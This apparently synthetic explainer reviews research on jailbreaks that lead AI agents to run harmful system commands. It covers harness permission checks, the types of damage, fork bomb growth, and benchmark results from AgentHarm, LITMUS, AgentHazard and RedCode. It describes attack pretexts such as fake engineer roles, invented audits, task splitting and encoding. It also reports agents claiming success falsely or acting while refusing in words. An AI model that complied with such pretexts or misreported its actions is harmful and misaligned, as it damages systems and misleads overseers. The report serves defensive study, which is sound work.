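# Jailbreak-style requests that push AI agents to run harmful system commands

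## How does a request to an AI agent become a system command?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in steps, reading the result of each step before taking the next. One widely used tool is the shell, a program that runs typed commands, such as those that list files or stop a service. Agents use the shell to write and test software, maintain servers and tidy up personal computers. They can also use it to delete files, leak passwords or stop a machine from working, and developers train the underlying models to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is wording or context meant to make a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. People first wrote jailbreaks to get forbidden text from chatbots, but the same wording can lead an agent to run a harmful command on a real machine.

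An agent framework, also called a harness, is the software between the model and the machine. It supplies the instructions, tools, memory and permission checks. Two examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and the open-source OpenClaw. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven frameworks and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model only produces text, so it affects the machine only when the framework acts on that text.

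### A harmless request, step by step

Suppose an employee types a message to an agent on a company server: the disk is nearly full, please free some space.

The framework first assembles the model's input. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a system in which this input contains the system prompt, the conversation so far, some start-up data and a list of the available tools with their parameters. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's messages. On this server, it might instruct the agent to help staff with maintenance and leave the payroll folder alone. The employee's request follows in the same context, and everything the tools return will be added there too.

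The model then produces either a text answer or a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in its parameters. This output uses a format such as JSON, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) explains. Here it names the shell and supplies a command that lists the largest folders. The command does not run on the server until the framework detects the tool call and acts on it. Some agents have little besides a shell and do everything through it, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

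The agent framework then checks whether the call is permitted. Claude Code first runs hooks, small scripts that can block a call, and then applies rules that deny a command or require asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules still apply to a call that a hook has approved. Barbaste and colleagues found that the open-source OpenCode allows most actions inside the project folder by default, while Google's Gemini CLI asks about each tool call in its default mode and about none in its "YOLO" mode. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) grades such differences on a scale from level 0, where the system only recommends, to level 3, where it plans and executes with little or no human involvement, and the same model can operate at either level.

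Listing folders is harmless, so the check passes and the framework starts the command. The command runs under an account on the machine and can read, change or delete whatever that account can. Pi, a deliberately minimal framework in the comparison by Barbaste and colleagues, runs its built-in tools with all the permissions of the user who started it. What a harmful command can affect also depends on where it runs. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) sorts coding agents by whether their commands run on the host machine, in a container, in a sandboxed subprocess or in a remote cloud environment.

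The output might show 40 gigabytes of old logs, 12 of installation files and 9 in a folder named "archive". The framework adds this to the context and calls the model again. The model produces a second tool call to check the age of the logs, then a third to delete them. The loop ends when the model replies in plain words instead of calling a tool, in this case to tell the employee that the disk has room again. In the research prototype of *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), the loop takes only 18 lines of code.

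The model's output specified the logs and left out the archive, though the employee had not named any files. A request to an agent states a goal, and the agent's commands are an interpretation of that goal, which leaves room for error and manipulation.

### Where a harmful request could fail

Another employee might ask the same agent to permanently erase a colleague's project. The request goes through the same steps and meets several obstacles.

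A guard model, a separate classifier that labels text or actions as safe or unsafe, could flag the message before the main model reads it, or the main model could refuse. If the main model produces the tool call instead, a rule could deny the command, or the framework could ask a human to approve it. If the command still runs, the account may lack permission to access the colleague's files, or a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files, network addresses and resources a program can reach) may block the command from reaching them. After the first command runs, the model reads its output and can still refuse to issue a second, though the first may already have done some damage.

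Persuasion works on only some of these obstacles. The wording of a request can affect whether the model refuses it and how a guard model that reads it judges it, but not what a file permission allows. Rules hold up better than refusals as long as the requester cannot edit them. In Claude Code, for example, deny rules block actions in every permission mode, according to Anthropic.

Human approval offers little protection against these requests, because the person who sees the prompt is the person who wants the files deleted. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dangerous requests to agents on a live operating system, uses a simulated user who says yes when the agent asks whether the user is sure. Approval makes more sense as a safeguard against mistakes, but even there habit weakens it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of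 those prompts presumably concern harmless commands, so the figure does not show that people would approve a destructive one, but it suggests that many approve prompts without much thought.

### Harmful text and harmful action

A model learns to refuse through training. After it has learned to continue text, its developers train it further on examples and ratings so that it tends to answer ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones. No line of code enforces this tendency, so the model may refuse a plain request, which states the harm openly, but accept the same request inside a cover story. One such story is role framing, which gives the user or the model a part to play, such as an authorised security tester.

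A successful jailbreak of a chatbot produces only text. If the text is a destructive command, the attacker still needs a machine to run it on and the rights to run it there. In Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, an ordinary assistant responds with text that "you must apply yourself", while an agent has tools to apply it. Zhang and colleagues separate a content jailbreak, which produces harmful text, from a behaviour jailbreak, which produces a dangerous operation on the system. They judge the first by what the model wrote and the second by the state of the machine afterwards.

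An agent's reply can disagree with what happened on the machine. Across the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested inside OpenClaw, the agent refused in words even though the operation had gone through in 2.9% to 4.8% of cases, and claimed success even though nothing had changed in another 4.6% to 6.0%. Automated judges labeled both the conversation and the machine's state. When humans checked 351 cases, the judge of the machine's state was wrong in about 2% and the judge of the conversation in about 4%. Either kind of error can make a matching case look like a mismatch, so the true rate may be a good deal lower than the combined 8% to 10%. Some mismatches surely remain, though, and a test based only on the transcript would miss them.

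Filtering text also protects less against harm from an agent than from a chatbot. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a combination of steps can cause harm even when the agent has permission to take each one. For example, reading a configuration file and sending a message are both routine, but an agent leaks a password if it finds one in the file and sends it to a stranger.

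### Why not simply type the command?

Someone who wants to delete files could type the command and skip the agent. For a person at their own laptop, with their own shell and a single destructive command in mind, that objection is right, and a jailbreak gains them next to nothing. The threat model has to be a different one. (A threat model specifies who the adversary is, what they want, what they can access and what the system assumes it can trust.)

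The clearest case is a requester without shell access. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a logged-in user or insider at a company who can talk to an agent on an employee workstation but cannot run shell commands any other way. An early analysis, *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), made much the same assumption about servers, with users reaching the machine only through the agent's interface. Shared assistants in a company chat and hosted agents on a provider's machines fit this description. The agent's account may well have rights that the requester lacks, and a successful request lets the requester use them. Security engineers have long called a program that can be misused this way a confused deputy.

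Another reason is that the attacker may lack skill. Luo and colleagues describe attackers who can use a command line and follow a tutorial but could not develop their own attack. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "naive" attacker who needs even less skill, supplying one written prompt and no code. An agent turns a description of the goal into commands that fit the particular machine, and corrects them if an attempt fails.

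An agent can also carry out a long series of steps without supervision. Luo and colleagues tested agents on 26 tasks that chain several stages of an intrusion, such as gaining higher privileges and then moving to another machine. Agents completed 19% of these chains on average, compared with 46% of single tasks that described a specific technique, so automation was the least reliable of the three benefits in their tests. It is also the benefit most likely to grow as models get better at long tasks.

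### Malice, injection and error

A log entry for a harmful command does not show what led the agent to run it. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent from the earlier example has deleted a folder of backups. A malicious user may have persuaded it to. The user may also have been innocent, and the agent may have read a file in which someone else had planted an instruction to delete the folder. This is called prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material the agent reads, such as a file or a web page, rather than given by its user. It could also be that there was no attacker and the model mistook the backups for clutter.

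Mistakes of the last kind happen in ordinary work. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and says the entries include the deletion of remote git branches (lines of work in a shared code repository). A 2024 paper by He and colleagues describes a less noticeable variant, in which the model gets one file name wrong and sends the correct recipient the wrong document, which is confidential.

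What follows is mainly about malicious users, who require different remedies from mistakes and injected instructions. Asking the user for approval can catch a mistake or an injected instruction, since the user wants neither, but it does not stop a user who wants the damage. Chu also places the attacks at different layers of the system, with jailbreaks targeting the foundation model and prompt injection targeting the agent's use of tools, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack that stays within another.

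Some attacks cross that boundary by putting jailbreak wording in injected text. One variant in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues places a false claim of a safety test in a skill file, a set of instructions that OpenClaw loads to learn how to do a task. A user could type the same claim into the chat. This report covers injection that uses such wording because the attack then depends on how the model responds to the pretext, whether it comes from a file or a user.

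### Four points at which to count success

Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that they count as successful. They can count a request as successful when the model accepts it, when the model issues a harmful command, when the command runs, or when the system changes in the way the requester wanted.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these can lie. Out of 100 harmful requests, suppose the following happens.

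| Stage (invented numbers) | Requests that get this far | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts | 70 | 30 met a refusal |
| It issues a harmful command | 50 | 20 led only to explanations, questions or a look around |
| The command runs | 35 | 15 hit a permission check or contained an error |
| The system changes | 20 | 15 finished without the effect, for instance because the target folder was already empty |

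Two researchers could truthfully report success rates of 70% and 20% for the same agent on the same day. The table also simplifies what happens in practice, since an agent that refuses in words but acts anyway would fail the first stage and pass the last.

Published figures also vary with the stage they measure. Luo and colleagues counted a refusal as bypassed once the agent had made at least one tool call, which happened in 52% of cases on average. Their hard-coded checks, such as whether a target file no longer exists, confirmed the intended effect in 30%. The 52% figure includes tool calls that only inspect the system, so it measures a stage between accepting the request and issuing a harmful command.

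Saha and colleagues tracked requests for malicious programs through four stages they defined, using models from 2024 and 2025. Given only a written prompt, the agents complied in 61% of cases, produced something harmful in 58%, produced harmful code free of syntax errors in 52%, and produced harmful code that ran to the end without an error in 27%. These rates are for writing programs, so they do not carry over directly to system commands, and running a program in a test container is not the same as damaging a real machine. When the attacker supplied a half-finished malicious file to complete, compliance rose to 78%, but the share of cases that produced working harmful code fell to 4%. Supplying the file therefore made the agents look more dangerous at the first stage but much safer at the last.

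Caution does little to explain why the rate was only 4%. In about half of those runs, the agent failed at least once to make the edit, and many of the programs lacked parts they needed to start. A low rate at the final stage can mean that the model refused or that it tried and failed, and only the results from earlier stages show which happened. Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem by choosing mostly models that also rank highly on an independent test of everyday OpenClaw tasks, so that a low success rate would be hard to attribute to incompetence.

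## What damage can a harmful command do?

Successful attacks can do very different damage. One command might copy a password and change nothing on the machine, while another might freeze the machine without reading or changing any files. Security engineers classify the damage by the property it breaks: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stay correct) or availability (systems stay usable).

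The usual formal definitions come from *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a 2004 US federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (Radack, 2004), an official bulletin on the standard, lists the corresponding losses as unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised modification or destruction, and disrupted access.

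Authorisation is hard to judge when an agent acts as a confused deputy, using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. If it prints the payroll folder for an employee who isn't allowed to see it, the breach is that the employee receives the contents, since the agent's account is allowed to read the files. The wrongly sent document that He and colleagues describe is the same kind of breach, and it violates "no read up", a classic access-control rule that forbids people to read material above their clearance.

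### What the commands do

Attacks on confidentiality usually read data and then send it somewhere. Credentials are an obvious target. People and programs use these passwords, private keys and access tokens to log in to other services, so one small file of them can give access to several other systems. A malicious user may not need to send the file anywhere, since the agent can print it in the chat.

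Sending files out matters more when the attacker is someone other than the user. A paper by He and colleagues describes an agent that backs up files to a server but has also received a planted instruction to send a copy to a second address. The real backup still arrives, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested agents with similar planted text, including instructions to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. The agents frequently followed the malicious instructions across this and two other new areas of risk. Those tests concern prompt injection, but the files would be just as exposed if the user had asked for the transfer.

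A command that attacks integrity changes or destroys data. It might overwrite a configuration file, edit a database record or delete a folder. Small edits can be worse than large ones because nothing stops working. If an agent changes one bank account number in the payroll data, the server runs as before and nobody notices the error until someone's salary doesn't arrive.

Adding an access key is another small edit. Many servers keep a list of the keys whose holders may log in remotely, and a command that appends one line to the list lets a stranger in until the line is removed. The command deletes no data, but it breaks integrity by improperly modifying the list. The attacker wants the resulting access, which lets them read, alter or delete whatever the account allows without having to persuade an agent again. This is why Radack advises that password files and key-management data always get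 the protection appropriate to the most critical user information.

Attacks on availability stop people from using a system, even though its data may be intact. The simplest is a command that shuts down a service, such as a database or a web server. Others use up the machine's processor time, memory, disk space or capacity for more processes (running programs). A full disk, for example, can make unrelated programs fail because they can no longer write their logs or temporary files. *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious tools that attackers offer to agents, also includes delays. A tool can keep an agent waiting with an endless loop, excessive retries or a long sleep. Even if the tool eventually returns a correct answer, the agent may be of little use by then.

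A command can make a system unavailable even when there is no attacker. A 2024 paper by He and colleagues describes a reasonable request that leads an agent to start an application, which then launches undocumented processes until it occupies every processor core. A faulty application might also keep taking memory without releasing it. A person would normally notice that the machine had stalled and close the program, but He and colleagues wrote that the agents of the time could not recognise such problems and act on them. They also worried about agents that plan by trying several actions at once, especially where one server hosts many such agents.

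The damage may also fall on someone else's machine. He et al. warn that a jailbroken agent could query an outside service repeatedly to look for weaknesses, copy its data or overload it. They expect ordinary bot detection to catch fewer of these agents, because an agent acting for a user follows the same protocols as a human visitor. They argue that this could happen but ran no experiment to test it.

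### Why deletion counts twice

A command that deletes a colleague's project causes a loss of both integrity and availability. NIST's definition of integrity loss covers destruction as well as improper modification, and the people who need the project can no longer open it.

Some commands harm the integrity of data but not its availability, or the reverse. If an agent alters a figure in a spreadsheet, everyone can still open the file, but its contents are wrong. If it disconnects the disk, the figures are still correct, but nobody can read them. Deletion normally harms both, but if there is a second live copy, staff can keep working from it, so availability hardly suffers even though the original is gone.

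Ransomware can also fall into more than one category. Its operators encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. *MalTool* classes file encryption as an attack on availability and applies it to the files that hold an agent's memory, knowledge base or user credentials. This makes sense because the agent can no longer read those files. But encryption that replaces the originals also modifies them without permission, so it breaks integrity too under NIST's definitions.

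Because of this overlap, a researcher who sorts tasks by property has to put each deletion under either integrity or availability, and the choice can change the measured success rate for both. The benchmark AgentHazard uses categories closer to the commands themselves, such as destructive actions and resource exhaustion.

### The arithmetic of a fork bomb

A fork bomb is a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine can start no more processes. Starting a copy is normal for a program, and a web server may do it to handle several visitors at once. In a fork bomb, though, each copy also starts copies and does nothing else. Reports of such programs go back to 1969.

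Suppose every process starts one copy of itself at each step and keeps running. Starting from one process, the number doubles at each step, so there are 2ⁿ processes after n steps. Ten steps give 1,024 processes, and fifteen give 32,768. If only the original process made copies, fifteen steps would give 16 processes, which any modern machine could handle.

If the operating system's process table, the list it uses to track processes, has room for 32,768 entries, the fork bomb fills about 3% of it after ten steps and half after fourteen. The next step fills the rest. At a tenth of a second per step, the table goes from 3% full to full in half a second, too fast for a person to react.

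A larger machine delays a fork bomb only slightly. If the machine has room for 128 times as many copies, the bomb needs only seven more doublings to fill it, because 2⁷ = 128. At 0.1 seconds per doubling, that takes another 0.7 seconds. Memory may run out first. If each copy needs one megabyte of its own, 32,768 copies need 32 gigabytes. Real fork bombs grow less regularly than this, because the copies compete for processor time and each doubling takes longer as the machine slows down.

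A fork bomb is hard to stop because the usual way to end a process is to run another program, and a full process table has no room for one. Ending a single copy also frees a place that another copy can take. If an agent runs on the same machine, its framework normally starts a new process for each shell command, so an agent that set off the bomb probably could not run the command to end it. A limit on the number of processes per account stops the growth early and keeps some room free for an administrator.

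### What it takes to recover

A fork bomb acts quickly, but it is one of the easier attacks to recover from. The copies exist only in the machine's memory, so a restart usually ends them, though they come back if someone has set the program to run at start-up. The files on the disk are mostly unchanged. The restart can still cause harm, because users lose unsaved work, long calculations have to begin again, and a hospital or a shop may not be able to do without the machine for even ten minutes.

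Restarting the server doesn't restore deleted files. A specialist can sometimes recover them from the disk, but a backup is more dependable, although it lacks any changes made after it was created. If the server makes a copy at midnight and an agent deletes a project at five in the afternoon, the team loses seventeen hours of changes. If the agent's account can also write to the backups, one request could destroy both the project and its backups.

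NIST's *Data Integrity*, a guide to recovering from ransomware and other destructive events, treats the integrity and availability of data together, which is consistent with deletion harming both. NIST's *Just Released*, the notice announcing the guide, lists malicious insiders and honest mistakes alongside destructive software as reasons to prepare. A backup helps in all these cases because people can restore a folder without knowing why it disappeared.

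Silent changes are harder to repair than deletions. If nobody notices the altered bank account number for three weeks, every nightly backup from those weeks contains it too, and the company may already have discarded the older ones. Someone also has to work out which records are wrong. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a companion guide on protecting data before an attack, therefore lists integrity checks and audit logs as well as backups. An integrity check compares data with an earlier fingerprint to reveal changes, and an audit log records who changed what.

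An administrator can remove an added access key in seconds, but finding it is harder, and by then the intruder may have created other ways in. Restoring the machine from a backup made after the key was added would also restore the key.

A command that leaks data may cause damage that the machine's owner can never fully repair, even if it leaves the machine unchanged, because leaked data cannot be made secret again. A company can replace a leaked password and disable the old one, which limits further damage as long as it remembers every service that accepted the old password, but it cannot do the same for leaked salaries or medical records.

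### The same command, different stakes

The seriousness of a loss also depends on whose data is affected. The NIST standard grades the potential impact on each property as low, moderate or high. Radack explains that low impact means an organisation can still perform its main functions, but noticeably less well. Moderate impact means it performs them significantly less well, or that individuals suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury. High impact means the organisation can't perform a main function, loses a large amount of money, or people suffer severe harm, which can include loss of life.

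In one of Radack's examples, an organisation might decide that a leak of public information would have low impact, but that its loss or corruption would have moderate impact. If a system holds several kinds of information, the standard gives the system the highest grade among them for each property. For example, a company server might hold a public price list, graded low for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability, and a payroll folder, graded high for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. The server would then be graded high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two.

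Copying the payroll folder off a company's server is a serious breach, though the command is almost identical to one that harmlessly copies the price list. Attack success rates do not capture this difference because they normally count each successful task once, whether it exposed every salary in the company or filled up a test disk.

### BashAgent and its 95 tasks

He and colleagues used the three properties to organise one of the early experiments on harmful commands, published in 2024 and presented at a workshop in April 2025. Their test agent, BashAgent, was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from the early days of ChatGPT, with the Unix shell bash as its tool. One variant had full access to its environment, while the other ran inside a Docker container, a common way to separate programs from the rest of a machine.

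The researchers collected and wrote 95 malicious tasks and ran them in AgentBench, a general framework for testing agents. AgentBench's own operating-system tasks are harmless. *AgentBench*, UK Government BEIS's documentation page for a version of the benchmark, gives the example of working out whether a program writes to a log every one, two or three seconds.

With full access, BashAgent accepted 90 of the 95 malicious tasks and produced an attacking command for each. Seventy-six of those commands succeeded.

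| Property attacked | Tasks | No attacking command | Command failed | Command succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 25 | 0 | 1 | 24 (96%) |
| Integrity | 35 | 0 | 5 | 30 (86%) |
| Availability | 35 | 5 | 8 | 22 (63%) |
| All | 95 | 5 | 14 | 76 (80%) |

The agent therefore failed to do damage in 19 cases, but only five of these look like refusals. In the other 14, the model went along with the request but its command did not work. Some of the five may not be refusals either, because He and colleagues counted accepting the request and producing an attacking command as a single step, so a model that agreed and then wrote something useless could be among them.

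All five refusals were on availability tasks. If the refusals had been spread at random among the 95 tasks, the chance of all five being in one category would have been about 1 in 80, so the pattern is probably not a coincidence. A request to exhaust a machine's resources may have fewer innocent readings than a request to open a file or change a setting. Equally, several of the tasks may have been near-copies that the model refused as a group, in which case the 1 in 80 figure means little.

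However, refusals do not explain most of the gap between the categories. The agent issued 30 availability commands, of which 22 (73%) worked. Had it accepted all 35 tasks and succeeded at the same rate, about 26 would have worked, still a lower share than for integrity or confidentiality. More of these attempts may have failed because exhausting a machine means overcoming its capacity and limits, whereas reading a file takes one correct command and the right permission. He and colleagues do not analyse the failures.

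The 95% acceptance rate does not show how well jailbreaks work, because He and colleagues did not compare jailbroken with plain wording. (They call the variant with full access "plain" because it runs without a container.) Their threat model assumes an attacker who can break the model's safety training, yet they describe the prompts only as having malicious intent. The paper and its appendix print none of the 95 tasks, so readers cannot tell how many of the 90 accepted tasks the model would also have accepted as plain requests, or check which property the deletions were classified under.

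Wording may have affected how these models responded. SecurityLab-UCD's *ai-agent-security* (2024), the code repository for the same work, includes a separate demonstration in which an agent handles identity numbers. Its instructions recommend a vaguer term for the numbers because naming them outright could trigger a refusal. This practical tip comes from people who had used the demonstration, and they gave no measurements to support it.

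The rates are out of date. They come from one model, several generations old, tested on 25 to 35 tasks per property, and a handful of different tasks could have changed any of the percentages noticeably. Newer tests such as LITMUS are a better guide to current agents. The distinction between a refusal and a failed command still matters, because a more capable model that was just as likely to comply would presumably have succeeded in some of those 14 failed cases.

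### The same attacks in a container

None of the attacks succeeded when He and colleagues ran the second variant, which confined BashAgent to a container. They used the same model and do not report that it refused more often, but the container limited what its commands could reach.

They conclude that safety training will not be enough to secure agents and that limits on access are necessary. The experiment tested only one old model, which is weak evidence for a claim about safety training in general. It does show that limits on access can protect a machine even when the agent's model agrees to nearly every request.

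It is harder to say how much protection another container would provide, because He and colleagues describe the settings only as "appropriate". They write in general terms that a sandbox should limit processor, memory and storage use and confine the agent to part of the file system. Protection depends on those settings. A container shares the core of the operating system with its host, so a fork bomb inside a container without a process limit can still disable the whole machine. If a container holds a password and has an open network connection, the agent can still send the password out. The repository refers readers to a separate copy of AgentBench for the sandbox and evaluation code.

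He et al. also do not report how well the confined agent did ordinary work. An agent that can reach nothing is safe but useless, so a report of a perfect score against attacks should also give the share of normal tasks the agent can still complete.

To protect secrets that an agent needs for its job, He and colleagues encrypted the data before the model read them. The model chose what to do with the encrypted values, and software outside the model decrypted the result. They ran 100 tasks in each condition. When the task was to pick out parts of an identity number, gpt-3.5-turbo and the newer gpt-4-turbo each completed 38% with encryption and 40% without. For sums and products, encryption lowered the rate from 99% to 85% with gpt-3.5-turbo and from 94% to 89% with gpt-4-turbo. He and colleagues conclude that encryption does not reduce usability, but the identity-number results support this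 better than the arithmetic results, where gpt-3.5-turbo's rate fell by 14 percentage points.

This kind of encryption keeps secrets from the model and the company that runs it. It offers little protection against a malicious user, because the agent decrypts the answer before giving it to the user.

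## How are role framing and other chatbot jailbreaks adapted to agents?

BashAgent complied with nearly every request He and colleagues gave it, so an attacker hardly needed a jailbreak. Most later models refuse at least some plain requests, so the attacker's wording matters. The usual explanation of how wording gets past a refusal comes from a study of chatbots, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

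Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which these aims conflict. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the prompt asks the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes. The model does so because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then unlikely to follow. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts claims of an educational or research purpose in the same class, since they strengthen the model's tendency to be helpful.

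Mismatched generalisation is a gap in what safety training covers. A model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it can understand some requests that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) gives the example of requests in Base64, a standard way to write any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model can read Base64, but its safety training may have included very little of it.

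Both explanations are hypotheses. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers still do not understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks. A role-playing prompt can both strengthen the model's tendency to help and differ from anything in its safety training, so its success does not show which effect was responsible.

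### From a forbidden answer to a forbidden action

An agent often has to get several steps right to complete a harmful task, so a jailbreak that leaves the model confused is of little use. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentHarm* that jailbroken models often start on a harmful reply and then refuse to continue. By then a chatbot may have given the harmful information, but an agent may not have finished the task.

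AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, was an early test of whether chatbot jailbreaks also work on agents. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and variations bring the total to 440. Each task needs between two and eight tools. The tools, which include a terminal, are all simulated and return prepared answers, so the results show whether an agent is willing and has the basic competence to carry out a task, not how much damage it would do. A harm score measures how much of the task the agent completed, mostly through fixed checks such as whether an email went to the right address.

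Many models of the time didn't need to be jailbroken. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of harmful requests made without a jailbreak, and GPT-4o mini refused 22%. Andriushchenko and colleagues then adapted a jailbreak template written for chatbots, mainly by changing the parts about the format of the answer. They tuned it mostly on a single example and used the same version on every model.

| Model (2024) | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, template | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, template |
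|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 13.5% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 3.5% | 15.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 92.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 90.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

The template removed most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals without making it less competent. The model scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks. The same template had no effect on Llama 3.1 405B, and Claude 3 Haiku refused more often with it than without. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the template universal only because they applied the same text everywhere.

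Another method applies only to agents. Some providers let a developer force the model to call a tool, so the reply begins with an action instead of a decision about whether to act. This resembles making the model start its reply with an enthusiastic yes. Forced calls raised Claude 3 Haiku's harm score from 11.1% to 33.9%. An employee who only types messages to an agent normally can't force tool calls.

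Most of these figures come from a single attempt. When the researchers let the models vary their answers and kept the best of five attempts, GPT-4o's score with the template rose from an average of 70.7% to 83.7%. An attacker who can retry will do better than the table shows.

Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks so that a written answer was enough, which let them compare agents with chatbots. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent versions. With the jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% in chat and 29.5% as an agent, while Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent (90.9%) than in chat (72.7%). The reported sample is 76 tasks, but it was probably smaller, because every percentage in the comparison matches a whole number of tasks out of 44 and several match none out of 76.

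### Role framing

In a chat, role framing usually relies on fiction. The user asks the model to play a character who answers everything, and the forbidden information is just as useful in a story. Fiction works poorly on agents because the attacker needs a real command, and a model that is telling a story may only narrate one. Attackers therefore use the role of someone whose job carries authority over the machine. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, describes a strategy of pressing the agent to act as an emergency responder or a senior infrastructure engineer, which implies that it is allowed to skip the normal safeguards. The user can also claim to hold such a job.

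The role changes who seems to be making the request and the harm a refusal might cause. A request to erase a colleague's project looks hostile from another employee, but from the engineer on duty during an outage it could be maintenance, and refusing could look more harmful than complying. This fits competing objectives well, because real engineers do make such requests and a model that refused them all would be a poor maintenance agent. The model also usually has no way to check whether the requester really is the engineer on duty.

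Like any other prompt wording, role framing does not change the file permissions of the agent's account. Zhang and colleagues found in LITMUS that it can also backfire.

### Audits, invented faults and old code

A claimed purpose can make a request look acceptable without changing anyone's identity. A chatbot user might say that the information is for research or teaching. For an agent, the purpose has to justify an action, and ordinary technical work offers many reasons, such as deleting a folder to test whether the backups work. Feng and colleagues list four versions. The attacker may present the damage as part of a security audit, as a diagnostic for an invented fault, as a necessary step before the system can be made safe, or as faithful maintenance of an old program that was always insecure.

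An attacker can also support the story with files on the agent's machine. A chatbot user can only describe a bug, but an agent can open an error log and run a failing test. In the cases Feng and colleagues built, the agent finds a task, an unfinished file and a check that has to pass, and it can only fill the gaps and pass the check by producing something harmful. The prompt may never ask for harm, because the agent discovers while working that finishing the job requires it.

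The same access to files could help the agent recognize that the story is false. Unlike a chatbot without tools, it can inspect the machine and find that nothing is broken, or that the folder it is supposed to clear holds this morning's work. Feng and colleagues do not report how often agents checked.

### Splitting a task into innocuous steps

Suppose the employee who wants the colleague's project gone asks the agent to move every project that nobody has opened this month to a temporary folder, and separately asks it to empty the temporary folders each night. Either request could be routine cleanup, but together they delete the project.

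A user who splits a harmful request across several chatbot messages has to collect and assemble the pieces of text, but when an agent carries out the steps, the machine keeps each result and the next command builds on it. No single message contains the harmful goal, so the model would have to infer it from the whole sequence. If safety training consists mainly of single requests, mismatched generalisation partly explains why this works. Another reason is that the steps themselves are often things a good agent ought to do.

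The steps can also be far apart in time. Chu describes attacks that plant something in an agent's memory and take effect weeks later. Chu found no benchmark in the surveyed literature that tests for harm that builds up across sessions. AgentHazard does not fill that gap because each of its cases runs on its own from start to finish.

### Encoding and other changes of format

An encoded request to a chatbot works only if the model can decode it but doesn't treat it like the plain version. An agent may instead pass the encoded part to a program on the machine, so the model may have to judge a request it has never seen in readable form. The encoding can also work against the attacker, since there are few ordinary reasons to ask for maintenance in unreadable code.

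Milder changes of format also affect refusals. RedCode-Exec, the part of the *RedCode* benchmark (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that covers running risky code, contains 4,050 test cases. They come from 25 scenarios, such as copying a password file, ending a system process and running a program with weak encryption. Each scenario is written as Python code, a brief English summary and a detailed English description, and 20 of the scenarios also have the same three versions for the shell language Bash. The agents ran in Docker containers, and scripts then checked the results, such as whether a file was really gone.

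For an agent based on GPT-3.5, the Python scenarios gave these results. The failure column is what remains after refusals and successes.

| Form of the request | Refused | Tried and failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.1% | 1.6% | 79.3% |
| Code after a persuasive introduction | 33.6% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Brief summary in English | 10.0% | 20.9% | 69.1% |
| Detailed description in English | 5.3% | 6.3% | 88.4% |

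The agent refused requests in English less often than requests in code. Guo and colleagues suggest that English seems less risky because the agent has to interpret it before running anything. Brief English summaries still led to less damage than code, because the agent had to write the program itself and often got it wrong.

Harmful requests sometimes get past a model more easily as code than as English. In another part of the benchmark, on writing malicious software, Guo and colleagues gave models the outline of a program to complete. Models seldom refused this format, even those that normally turn down malware requests in English. Refusal rates varied widely, though. GPT-4 refused 13.8% of the outlines, while Anthropic's Claude Opus refused 98.9%.

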